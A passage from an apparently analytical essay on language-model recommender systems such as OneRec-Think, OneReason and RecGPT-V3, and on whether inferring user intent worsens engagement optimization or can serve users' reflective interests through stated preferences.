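The team then removed this help. In the second round of training, the model receives the whole history, in which the five cooking videos are scattered among eight others, and it must produce both the rationale and the chosen item. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\tau \mid H) - \log P(s_{n+1} \mid H, \tau)$$

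where *H* is the raw history. The first term penalizes the model for departing from the prepared rationale, the second for missing the item. Each term adds up the errors on individual tokens, so a rationale of eighty words contributes many more of them than an item with three codes. Much of the training therefore goes into reproducing the wording of the explanation.

The pruning step is sensible because histories on a video app are long and full of accidental activity, and a model that tries to explain a choice from all of it may rely on something irrelevant. But the procedure selects evidence by its similarity to the item the user chose. If Lin taps on the discounted shoes, the system gathers the ten past items most similar to them and generates an explanation of why a person with that history would want the shoes. The explanation will describe a committed runner. The evidence would probably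 omit her searches for fishing reels and the two unworn pairs of shoes in her closet. If she buys the reel instead, the ten most similar items may be mostly sports gear, and the model would have to invent a connection between running and fishing.

The prompt is also written as if each choice matches the user's interests. Because the model has to explain why the item "aligns with their preferences", the training data will contain few rationales that attribute a tap to boredom, a misleading thumbnail or a discount. A model trained on these rationales learns to describe all behavior as an expression of taste. It can become very good at predicting Lin's next tap without representing the difference between what interests her on reflection and what she taps out of habit.

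Once in use, however, the model has to write its trace without knowing what the user will choose, so hindsight helps only where the user's history points toward that choice. Some of the resulting traces go well beyond matching topics. In one, the model connected a user's sports and military videos with searches about teenage rebellion, and concluded that the user was having trouble as a parent. A recommender that only tracks topics would have offered more sports. The inference may be right, and the user may welcome help, but it rests on a handful of searches. After this stage, Liu and colleagues refined the traces with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its trace leads to the item the user chose.

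### Reasoning before the app opens

An 8-billion-parameter model cannot write a reasoning trace in the time a user waits for a video to load. Liu and colleagues' solution, Think-Ahead, uses the order of an item's codes. The first two codes identify a kind of content, and the third identifies a particular item within that kind.

Offline, before the user opens the app, the full model writes several different traces for that user. For each trace it generates only the first two codes of promising items, and the system stores the resulting pairs. When the user arrives, a fast OneRec model without written reasoning adds the last code. Kuaishou keeps this model up to date in real time, and it solves

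$$\hat{s}_{n+1} = \arg\max_{s}\; P_{\text{fast}}(s \mid s_1, \dots, s_n) \quad \text{such that } (s^1, s^2) \in \mathcal{C}_u$$

The set on the right holds the stored pairs for user *u*. The fast model picks the most probable item whose first two codes are one of these pairs. Suppose the large model writes four traces for Lin and stores eight pairs for each. Lin then has at most 32 stored pairs, out of about 67 million possible ones. Each pair can begin up to 8,192 IDs, so the fast model chooses among as many as 262,144 IDs.

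The large model can therefore be slow, while the fast one responds to what the user did a minute ago. However, the list may miss a purpose that arises after the offline run. If that run took place before Lin first searched for a reel, the list probably contains no fishing pairs, and the fast model cannot add any, however clear her purpose has become.

Even correct reasoning also has limited influence in this design, because it only affects which pairs go on the list. The fast model, trained on past behavior, then selects from the list by predicting what the user will do, and it does not receive the reasoning traces. If one trace correctly proposes a present and another proposes running gear, both sets of pairs go on the list, and the fast model might well rank the running gear higher.

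### Recommendation as abduction

Kuaishou's team was puzzled by the first results from OneRec-Think and its successor, OpenOneRec. Thinking mode, in which the model writes a reasoning trace before naming an item, showed no significant advantage on recommendation benchmarks over naming items directly. *OneReason Technical Report* attributes this to the models' poor grasp of what the item codes meant and to traces that lacked the right structure for the task.

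Training models on mathematics or programming usually rewards deduction, in which each step follows from the one before and the answer is right or wrong. The OneRec team argues that recommendation calls for abduction, which is reasoning from evidence to its best explanation. Several items can suit a user at once, and nobody can observe the user's intent directly. Lin may be searching for reels because she has a new hobby or needs a present, or a relative may have borrowed her phone. In its reasoning trace, a model should state such hypotheses, compare how well the user's history supports them, and choose one even though others remain possible.

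The team splits this skill into four levels, numbered R0 to R3, and builds training examples for each. At R0, perception, the model learns what an item is by explaining its ID one code at a time. For one video, the first code suggests content centered on a character, the second narrows it to a young woman's appearance and fashion, and the third adds a strong personal style. The team also removed caption details that three codes could not encode, because training on them would have taught the model to make up details. Exact prices became price bands, and "pink top with a brown skirt" became "top with a skirt".

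R1, derivation, links one item to the next. Kuaishou's logs include cases in which someone watched a video and then searched for and engaged with a product. A large language model reviewed these video-product pairs, along with pairs of videos that the same people tend to like, and the team kept only pairs whose connection was evident from the items' descriptions. In one example, the first video gives flooring prices per square meter. The reasoning trace links it to a home furnishing video on the grounds that someone working out the cost of a floor is already picturing the finished room and will soon be buying bedding and rugs too. The training data included about 400,000 such examples.

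R2, evolution, concerns change over time. One language model extracts chains of actions from a user's timeline, such as a search that leads to a comparison and then to a purchase. A second model applies eleven checks and rejects chains that rest on coincidence, ordinary drift within a category, or what the team calls mind-reading. The checks are useful because a language model can make a story out of almost any sequence of events. But both the extractor and the checker are language models, and they work from the log without input from the user.

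R3 combines the other levels into a recommendation. In its training traces, the model first summarizes the type of user, then lists a few interests that the recent history supports, and finally weighs them against each other and chooses. In one case, the history of a middle-aged woman suggested six interests: household cleaning, clothes for her children, health, snacks, her own clothes and skincare, and property and local news. The trace ended with cleaning and children's clothes because searches, clicks, purchases and long viewing all supported them, whereas she mostly just browsed the news. Traces with one, three or five interests gave better recommendations than traces with ten or twenty.

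The summary of the user can prevent crude mistakes. If an account plays cartoons in the morning, cooking videos before dinner and sport late at night, the model should infer in its trace that several people may share the phone, and recommend for whoever seems to be using it now. Lin's shop could use the same idea so that when someone borrows her phone, their activity doesn't distort her profile.

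Another of the team's examples has less to do with what a person needs. It describes a user who spends a long time in shopping livestreams, repeatedly taps the shopping cart and follows limited-time offers. In the trace, the model classifies her as a live-shopping enthusiast and concludes that the reasoning should prioritize the hosts she trusts, the things she usually buys and the timing of promotions. This may all be accurate, but it describes what gets her to buy, and it would be the same whether she enjoyed this shopping or was trying to stop.

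As in OneRec-Think, the model that writes the R3 examples knows what the user did next. Under the new rules, it must write as if it didn't know, so it may not name the item, give its codes or mention anything found only in the answer. This corrects a flaw in the earlier data, where the French pastry rationale ended with the codes of the video that the model was supposed to predict. Hindsight still shapes the argument, because the writing model knows which hypothesis must turn out to be right and the team scores traces partly on whether their conclusions match the actual outcome. The other four criteria are leaks of the answer, logic, fidelity to the history and usefulness for recommendation. A trace that presented Lin's impulsive tap as a considered choice could do well on all five, provided that it cited real purchases.

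### Four specialists, then one model

OneReason recommends short videos, products, advertisements and livestreams. Thinking mode did worse than direct prediction when the team applied reinforcement learning to all four domains at once, but better when it trained on a single domain. The team's explanation is that people come to the domains with different intents, so what helps the model in one can interfere with another. For example, someone may watch fishing videos to relax without wanting to buy a rod.

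The team therefore trained four specialists, one per domain, and looked for ways to combine them. In rejection sampling, each specialist writes many traces with recommendations. The team keeps those that led to an item the user really chose, discards traces of poor quality, and trains a single model on the rest. In the second method, distillation, the single model writes its own traces, and the specialist for that domain scores each token by comparing two probabilities:

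$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

Here *y* is the token the student model wrote at position *t*. Suppose the student wrote "fishing" after giving it a probability of 0.1. If the product specialist gives it 0.4 in the same context, the score is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the word more likely in that context. If the specialist gives it 0.02, the score is about −1.61, and training makes it less likely.

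Rejection sampling and distillation both beat mixed training, in which the model trains on everything at once. The team measured how many of the items that users went on to engage with were among the model's top 64 predictions. In thinking mode, this share was 16.0 percent for livestreams after mixed training, 18.4 percent after rejection sampling and 18.9 percent after distillation. For short videos, the figures were 0.14, 0.24 and 0.18 percent. These short-video gains are large in relative terms, and predicting the exact video from a huge catalog is hard. But even the best version missed more than 99 percent of the videos, so a confident reasoning trace about what someone wants to watch next deserves some caution.

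The team illustrates the effect of the combined training with a male student who mostly watched streams of one shooting game. Before the training, the model's reasoning trace predicted that he would watch more of that game. Afterward, the trace generalized from that game to tactical shooters and then predicted *Delta Force*, a new title that matched what he watched next. This was the kind of abduction the team hoped for. However, the only direct sign of his interest in the new game was one click on an ad for it, and it is impossible to tell from the log whether the ad revealed a taste he already had or helped create it. Kuaishou has since deployed OneReason to recommend advertisements for local services.

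### Ten tokens in place of a trace

Kuaishou avoided generating long reasoning traces during recommendation by writing them in advance. Alibaba's RecGPT-V3 makes the traces much shorter. First, a larger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, receives a persona and the shopper's recent clicks and writes a trace of a few thousand tokens, followed by item tags. RecGPT-V3 learns to write such traces itself, and then the engineers replace the text with at most ten latent tokens.

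A latent token is a new entry in the model's vocabulary that doesn't correspond to any word. The tokens are the same for every shopper, but the internal state the model computes at each one depends on that shopper's persona and clicks. The model can process ten latent tokens at once, whereas it has to generate a written reasoning trace one token at a time.

To decide what each latent token should stand for, the engineers cut the trace into consecutive segments. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* gives the number of tokens as

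$$K = \min\!\left(\left\lceil \frac{N}{C} \right\rceil,\; K_{\max}\right)$$

*N* is the number of lines in the trace, *C* is the number of lines per segment, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The team set *C* to 20 and the maximum number of latent tokens to 10. A trace of 150 lines gives 150/20 = 7.5, which rounds up to 8 tokens. The first seven stand for 20 lines each and the eighth for the last 10. A trace of 230 lines would need 12 tokens, but the limit of 10 means that the last 30 lines are left out. This could omit important reasoning, because in the team's examples the model tends to describe the shopper at the start and narrow down its list of products at the end.

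Cutting up the trace does not yet put any meaning into the tokens. For that, the team uses a reconstruction task. It hides some segments, puts the matching latent tokens in their place, and trains the model to restore the missing text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{J}) = -\log p\left(R_{\mathcal{J}} \mid x,\, e_1, \dots, e_K,\, y\right)$$

The set 𝒥 lists the hidden segments, and *R* is their text. The model receives the shopper's data *x*, the final tags *y*, and an *e* for each segment, which is the latent token if the segment is hidden and the original text otherwise.

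Suppose Lin's trace has 60 lines and therefore three segments. The first describes her purchases and searches, the second lists possible presents for someone who fishes, and the third narrows the list to specific products. In the easiest version of the task, the team hides only the second segment, and the text on either side gives strong clues. The team then hides two segments and, in the hardest version, all three. In that version, the model has to produce the whole argument from Lin's data, three latent tokens and the final tags.

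The resulting system can skip writing out its reasoning as text in normal use and produce it on request. In one production case, the model expanded eight latent tokens into a description of a car owner who likes cartoon accessories, citing Miffy and Hello Kitty items from her clicks as evidence. The description is readable and fits her history, but the model also had access to that history and the final tags, so it could have written much of the description without the latent tokens.

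Compressing the written traces into latent tokens reduces accuracy only slightly. Counted by product category, the model's top 30 predictions captured 35.1 percent of users' later clicks with written traces and 34.6 percent with latent tokens. The time to process 1,000 cases fell from 17 minutes to about 5.

### Reasoning without rationales

Latent reasoning is older than RecGPT-V3 and began in recommenders without language models. *Think Before Recommend* (2025) was among the first to replace a single pass over the user's history with several. *Deliberate Latent Reasoning for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The model turns the history into a list of numbers, from which it would normally predict the next item. Instead, it appends the list to the history as if it were another item and processes everything again to get a new list. After a fixed number of rounds,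 it predicts the next item from the latest list. *Intuition-Guided Latent Reasoning for LLM-Based Recommendation* (2026) compares replacing one pass with several to moving from quick, intuitive thinking to slow deliberation.

The comparison overstates the similarity, because nothing in the procedure requires the intermediate lists to represent thoughts. *S²GR* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that the intermediate states have no clear meaning and that training offers no reliable signal about what they should contain. RecGPT-V3's reconstruction task supplies such a signal by tying each token to a passage of text. In *RecRec*, Deng (2026) criticizes most methods for a different reason, that they use the same list of numbers for both reasoning and prediction. Deng's model refines several interests in a space separate from the one used for prediction. Engineers can then change the number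 of rounds of refinement without retraining the model.

PauseRec, a system by He and colleagues, omits written rationales. They found that the internal representations of words and item codes drift apart during training, so what a model writes has only a weak influence on the codes it generates. PauseRec instead puts a few "pause" tokens between the history and the item. Training first adjusts only the pause token, scattered through item descriptions, so that its representation falls between those of words and codes. After that, the model trains only on predicting the next item. On Amazon data, PauseRec was up to 6.22 percent more accurate than the standard methods with written reasoning, and it ran up to 71.3 percent faster. Those data sets are small compared with Kuaishou's, but the result suggests that some of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation, regardless of what the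 model writes.

The model in *R²ec* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) reasons in words and has two outputs. One writes the reasoning, and the other scores every item by comparing the model's final internal state with a stored representation of that item, so the model does not have to generate item codes. *R²ec* argues that each word of reasoning directly changes the scores because both outputs work from the same internal state. The model starts without examples of good reasoning and learns by reinforcement which kinds of text lead to better recommendations. It came to use several strategies, including describing the situation in which someone would use a product and ruling out types of product the person would dislike.

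This avoids the hindsight in Kuaishou's rationales, because the model doesn't have to justify a choice it has already seen. It also means the text doesn't have to describe the user accurately, as long as it helps predict what the user does. PauseRec produces no description of the user at all, so it reasons before recommending without inferring intent in any form a person could check. If it recommends running shoes after its pauses, the system contains no statement that Lin is shopping for herself tonight, so she has nothing to correct.

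## The case that intent inference strengthens engagement optimization

Engineers judge a recommender's reasoning largely by how well it predicts what people do next, whether it reasons in sentences, latent tokens or pauses. Critics who expect intent inference to strengthen engagement optimization start from this fact. Their argument applies even when the inferences are correct, and is most worrying in that case.

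Suppose a language model could truthfully describe Lin either as a committed runner who rarely resists a discount or as someone who has more shoes than she needs and wants to save money. If the first description leads to better predictions of what she taps, training will make the model more likely to write descriptions like it. OneRec-Think's reinforcement learning works this way, although the rewards in other systems are more mixed.

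Predictive accuracy is a weak test of whether a system has correctly inferred a hidden variable such as intent. *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of margarine consumption, which may correlate well with the divorce rate without affecting it. The paper proposes trusting an inferred value only if it supports good predictions in a wide variety of situations, beyond the one in the training data. Lin's shop could learn more about her by hiding its discounts for a month, or by making her wait a day before paying. Without such changes, the log mostly records how she behaves when discounts are on the page and checkout takes seconds.

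A system that keeps anything that predicts behavior will learn what influences the user, including habits and weaknesses the user would rather not have. Greater accuracy does not solve this. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue that modern algorithms, though sophisticated and accurate, fail to reflect people's preferences when the algorithms learn from decisions affected by psychological biases.

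Language models could make the problem worse through their ability to apply general knowledge, which RecGPT's designers value most. The knowledge that leads a model to suggest a bath thermometer to a new parent also covers what compulsive collectors buy and how people behave when an offer is about to expire. An older recommender would have to learn a weakness like these from many clicks, but a language model might recognize it from a few and suggest products the person has never seen.

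### A collector who wants to save

Jun, another invented shopper, collects figurines that come in sealed boxes. He has a cupboard full of duplicates and wants to save for a deposit on an apartment. The shop can show him a generic bestseller, a limited-edition figurine, or a cheap repair kit for a jacket he was going to replace. The table gives his chance of clicking on each item, the share of those clicks he would later endorse, and the resulting clicks per 1,000 times the item appears.

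| Item | Chance of a click | Share endorsed later | Endorsed clicks | Regretted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic bestseller | 4% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Figurine, from the inferred collecting habit | 12% | 20% | 24 | 96 |
| Repair kit, from the inferred wish to save | 5% | 80% | 40 | 10 |

A system picks the figurine if it maximizes total clicks and the repair kit if it maximizes endorsed clicks. The figurine gets three times as many clicks as the bestseller, so an A/B test on click-through rate would show a large gain. But endorsed clicks rise only from 20 to 24, while regretted clicks rise from 20 to 96. A team that counted only endorsed clicks would still see a 20 percent improvement, and would miss the problem unless it also counted regretted clicks or compared the figurine with the repair kit.

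The system correctly inferred both Jun's wish to save and his collecting habit. If it had inferred only his wish to save, it would have optimized for clicks by recommending the repair kit, which would have had a click rate of 5 percent against 4 percent for the alternative, and his endorsed clicks would have doubled. Inferring the collecting habit as well made the system more accurate but left him worse off.

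But the two objectives often favor the same item. Suppose Jun's kettle breaks and he searches for a new one. The system infers that he needs a kettle tonight and finds one that he has a 15 percent chance of clicking, and he would later endorse 90 percent of those clicks. That makes 135 endorsed clicks and 15 regretted ones per 1,000 showings, so the kettle ranks above the other three items under either objective, and better inference helps him. How much harm intent inference does depends on how often real situations resemble the figurine case rather than the kettle case, and we can't estimate that from invented numbers.

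The shop could also use its inference about Jun's habit to serve him if it had a different objective. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that algorithms can act as thought partners that bring people closer to "reflective equilibrium", roughly a settled view of what they want after thinking it through. A shop with that aim could use what it knows about Jun's habit to keep figurines off his page.

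### Two selves and a bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models the conflict between impulse and reflection mathematically. It begins with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. Like the host, the platform in the model tries to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

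Each user has two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. The user consumes items one after another, and three properties of the content determine what happens. Its value *v* is what an item is worth to system 2 on average. Its span *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. Its "moreishness" *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. The user's time also has a value elsewhere, *W* per item. The expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected net benefit to system 2, *S*, are

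$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each equation covers the items the user consumes while system 2 is interested. The second covers the items after that, which lengthen the session but give system 2 no benefit and each reduce its utility by *W*. If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps the user off the platform altogether.

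Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is one-half. With no moreishness (*p* = 0), the user consumes 2 items on average and gains 4. When *p* rises to 0.5, the user consumes 3 items and gains 3. At 0.75 the user consumes 5 items and gains 1, and at 0.8 the user consumes 6 and gains nothing. If *p* rises above 0.8, the user quits the platform entirely. Engagement therefore peaks where the user's benefit reaches zero, and the paper proves that this happens whenever only moreishness changes.

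If the platform instead leaves *p* at zero and raises the span to two-thirds, the session again grows from 2 items to 3, but the gain rises from 4 to 6. Both changes produce a three-item session, so the platform can't tell from session length whether the user gained 3 or 6. Many real changes fall between these two cases, because content that appeals to impulse can also be more enjoyable on reflection. Benefit and engagement may then rise together for a while before diverging.

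The paper also proves what must be true when the most engaging content is not the best for the user. Either it is more moreish than the best content, or it has a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. In the opposite case, if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement costs the user little. Let α be the highest moreishness of any content, and suppose every item's value lies within β of some number *v*₀. The user then loses at most

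$$2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{best}}] + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where *T* is the session length under the content that is best for the user. With α and β at 0.1, *v*₀ at 3 and a session of 2 items, the loss is at most about 0.74, out of a benefit of roughly 4.

The model also covers pages that offer many items at once, such as a shop's. If each item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *d* items does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*. At 10 percent per item, a page of six has a 47 percent chance of triggering an impulsive choice. If the recommender learns more about the shopper's weaknesses and raises the figure to 20 percent per item, the chance for the page rises to 74 percent. Learning more about the shopper's goals would instead raise the value of the items, but either change could produce more taps.

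Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that more behavioral data cannot remove this ambiguity. They compare the problem to sonar: a submarine commander needs physics to convert echo times into distances, and inferring mental states from behavior likewise requires a theory of how mental states produce it. Their example is a smart pantry that correctly predicts its owner will eat Doritos and keeps restocking them, even though the owner wishes it would stop.

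A language model would not supply the missing theory if its training rewarded only accurate predictions of eating. It has learned from many descriptions of temptation and regret, so it could well infer that the owner has a problem with Doritos. But the reward would not lead it to treat the problem differently from a love of tomatoes.

### Inferring the intent and acting against it

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to include a platform that infers what a user came to do. The algorithm starts each session with an uncertain estimate of the user's intent. It updates that estimate after each interaction and then recommends whatever maximizes engagement given the estimate.

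In one example, a user opens a music app at work to hear something calm, but also loves a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Suppose the singer's music keeps the user listening for 10 songs on average and calm music for 4. If the user always accepts the singer, the algorithm will recommend the singer even when it knows for certain that the user wants to concentrate. In Shirali's model, the user can change this only by refusing the singer often enough. Accepting with probability *f* gives the platform an average of 10*f* songs, so the user has to accept less than 40 percent of the time to make calm music the better choice for the platform.

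Each time users refuse a recommendation, they give up music that is still worth something to them. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile. The others end up serving the algorithm's objective, even though the model lets users commit to a strategy first. This result formalizes the critics' argument that the algorithm can know the user's purpose and still act against it, because the purpose enters its calculation only through its effect on engagement.

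### Trying to separate utility from impulse

Researchers have looked for behavior that reveals utility, meaning the benefit that system 2 gets. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using return visits. They assume that an impulsive session may bring someone back soon but that its pull fades quickly, while a useful session has a longer effect. They write the rate of visits at time *t* as

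$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t} \left( a_{t'}\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 (t-t')} + b_{t'}\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 (t-t')} \right)$$

Here μ is a baseline rate, and the sum runs over past visits at times *t′*. The parameters *a* and *b* measure how strongly each visit triggers another through impulse and through utility, and β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade. Most of the experiments use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If time is measured in days, the impulse effect falls to 2 percent of its initial strength after a day, while the utility effect falls to 37 percent. A burst of visits within hours therefore suggests impulse, and a higher rate of visits days later suggests utility.

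Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data on visits and their content determines the effects of impulse and utility. On simulated data, ranking items by estimated utility gave users the highest utility possible in that setup. Ranking by a mixture of impulse and utility gave them roughly half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly.

The proof shows that the separation is possible in principle, but it is far from a working method. The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the method could not tell the two effects apart when they faded at the same speed. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people keep coming back however little they gain. The method needs a lot of data, too. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day about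 280 years. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave alike.

The proof also assumes that what a user is shown in a session does not depend on when their earlier visits took place. This fits intent-inferring systems badly, because systems such as RecGPT-V3 adjust their recommendations to recent actions.

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) combine choices with ratings. They give each item an enrichment score, for its real value to the user, and a temptation score, for its immediate appeal. People weigh temptation more heavily when they choose and enrichment more heavily when they rate. In the simulations, the typical weight on enrichment was about 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings, with the rest on temptation. Suppose that for Lin the shoes score 2 for enrichment and 10 for temptation, and the reel scores 8 and 4. With these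 weights, she chooses the shoes, by 8 to 5, but rates the reel higher, by 7 to 4. From her choice alone, a shop could not distinguish the shoes from an item that scores 8 on both. If it also had her rating and the weights, it could solve for the two scores.

This work also shows when click-based ranking can help. A tempting cat video is an improvement if the user would otherwise be gambling online, but it does harm if they would otherwise be studying for an exam. In simulations of the first case, click-based ranking beat ranking by ratings. Anwar and colleagues got the best results in both cases from a method that accounts for what the person would do instead. They repeated the test with real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but they had to simulate the choices, so it remains unclear how well the method would infer temptation from real behavior. The method also requires asking users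 for ratings.

### What Twitter users wanted to see

These models show that engagement and reflective interest can diverge. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), provides evidence that engagement and people's stated preferences do diverge. In February 2023, the team recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

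Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets picked by the engagement-based ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers varied). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking's tweets also expressed more anger than the chronological selection, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, so users' behavior supported the ranking more clearly than their answers did.

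The small positive overall result counts against a sweeping version of the critics' argument. Most of the ranking's picks were at least as welcome as the alternative, and the conflict appeared in the political content, where the anger was strongest. This resembles the contrast between Jun's kettle and his figurines.

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Stated preferences can reflect biases too, and a quick answer about a tweet is not a considered judgment.

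The audit has other limits. It covers a single period, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They judged about twenty tweets in a questionnaire, which is different from scrolling past them, and they may have tired of the questions. Most importantly, Twitter's ranking predicted ten types of engagement without writing descriptions of users' motives. The audit therefore supports the premise that engagement and stated preference diverge, but it cannot show whether intent inference widens the gap.

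### Payments and return visits

Defenders of intent inference in shops can answer that a purchase is a costly signal. Lin can tap on the shoes without thinking, but buying them costs $90 and requires choosing a size. Shirali gives this reply some theoretical support. Users need much less foresight to steer the algorithm if they can show their disinterest through a small effort, such as an extra click that doesn't benefit them.

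An audit of Facebook described in *The Inversion Problem* supports the same conclusion. The algorithm that orders friends' posts ranked them lower when they came from friends of a different race or religion, although users said they valued these posts just as much. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show this pattern, and people choose friends more deliberately than they react to posts.

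More deliberate signals should therefore reduce the problem, but *The Inversion Problem* warns that signals "less prone to bias" are still biased. Jun pays for every figurine, so if the numbers in the table referred to purchases instead of clicks, a system that maximized purchases would still pick the figurine.

Another reply is that users leave platforms they regret using. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to stay longer with services that benefit them, so a company that optimizes for retention should do less harm than one that optimizes for clicks. In the two-selves model, though, users leave only when their benefit falls below zero, so a platform that maximizes engagement can push that benefit down to zero without losing them.

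People may also keep returning out of habit. Saig and Rosenfeld write in *Learning to Take a Break* that pushing users to consume more risks driving them away or creating addictive habits, and that only the first shows up as lost users. Milli and colleagues had expected retention testing to favor tweets that left people happier and less angry. Their participants reported slightly more happiness after the tweets in the engagement-based timeline, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

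The gap may well be smaller in shopping than in video. The two-selves model fits a feed that plays the next clip automatically, whereas a shopper has to stop and decide before paying. Many purchases, like the kettle, also have a clear purpose and involve little temptation. However, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* cites evidence of inconsistent preferences in grocery shopping too, including a study of online orders titled "I'll have the ice cream soon and the vegetables later". Some platforms also combine video and shopping, as Kuaishou does with OneReason's video-product pairs, so they can use what a person watches on impulse as evidence of what to sell them.

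## The case for letting users state or correct their intent

A payment or a return visit is only indirect evidence of what someone values. Lin could give the shop direct evidence by writing, "No running shoes until spring, I'm saving for a race." The third view in the debate is that an inferred intent tracks a person's reflective interest only if the person can read it and change it, and the change takes effect.

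Each of the three conditions prevents a different failure. If Lin can't read the shop's account of her, she won't find out that it lists her as an angler because she bought one reel. If she can read the account but not change it, she has to correct it through her behavior, and Shirali's model shows how burdensome that can be. If her corrections don't affect the ranking, she has wasted her time. RecGPT's memory already consists of plain-language notes, so Taobao could meet the first condition with fairly little work, but the other two would take more.

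A shop could let Lin state or correct her intent in several ways. She could type a request in her own words, which can cover a purpose no model has guessed, such as buying tonight's present. She could edit a profile the system has written, so she only has to spot its mistakes. She could answer a survey about items she has already seen, and the shop could use such answers to predict how other people would respond. Or she could use an agent, a program that reviews the shop's suggestions on her behalf before she sees them.

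### What a sentence adds to a history

Suppose Lin buys a wide white running shoe for $70. The shop can't tell from its log whether she cared about the width, the color or the price, and it might need several more purchases to find out. She could tell the shop directly by writing "wide fit, under $80, any color".

Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, start from the same idea, that people care more about the features of items than about the items themselves. They compared three ways to represent a user: a record of the items the person has interacted with, a free-form text profile of their preferences, and a table of features that a language model extracts from the text. When the system had little history, predictions from text were much more accurate than collaborative filtering, the standard method of predicting a person's choices from those of people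 with similar histories. Text remained competitive as histories grew, and combining all three representations worked best.

*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) had already compared written preferences with item histories for people who were new to a service. The result from Cruz and colleagues suggests that text is still useful even after the service has logged a long history for a user. They also found that the table kept most of the text's predictive value. This could make control easier, since Lin can check a row that reads "maximum price: $80" faster than a paragraph.

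In October 2026, Meta added a chatbot prompt to Facebook's "Your Algorithm" setting, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Users can type what they want to see in the main feed and in Reels, the short-video section. They can also add topics to the list of interests that the system has inferred, or remove them. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may now ask a follow-up question. This should help because the tap alone is ambiguous. Lin, for example, might tap "Not interested" on a post about running shoes because she dislikes the brand, has enough shoes or is trying to save money.

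The tool extends one that Meta already offered on Instagram and Threads, as 24matins' *L'algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes* (2026) reports. On Instagram, an icon in Reels opens a list of the interests the system has detected. Users can confirm or remove these interests and add others, according to Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign*. Meta's controls therefore meet the first two conditions, at least for topics. Facebook says recommendations change in real time, but that doesn't establish how large or lasting the change is.

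### Spotify's written taste profiles

Spotify has published more evidence about the effect of its controls. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes taste profiles for millions of Spotify users. A language model receives a summary of what each person plays, follows and hides, and when during the week. It uses this to describe their taste in music, podcasts and audiobooks, and their listening routines. Users can add a note such as "more jazz". The system filters these notes for relevance and safety and keeps them separate from the listening data so that the model can distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones.

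Users can leave notes on their profiles but cannot edit the text directly, and a note affects the profile only when the model next rewrites it. *TEARS* (2024), an earlier research system, let users edit the profile itself.

Fazelnia and colleagues first tested whether the profiles help predict which tracks people will play. They used the mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_j}$$

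where the rank is the position of the right track in the list for test case *j*. A right answer in first place counts as 1, in second place as one-half, and in third place as one-third. Listening data alone scored 0.956, the profile alone 0.937, and the two together 0.962, a gain of 0.6 percent over listening data alone. Only about 30 percent of users got better predictions than they did from listening data alone.

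The second test measured the ranking of search results against a baseline model with no information about the user. The text profile improved the ranking by 0.9 percent, listening data by 1.7 percent and the combination by 2.2 percent. Adding the profile to the listening data therefore gained only about half a percentage point. Small gains are unsurprising, since a model writes the profile from the same listening data.

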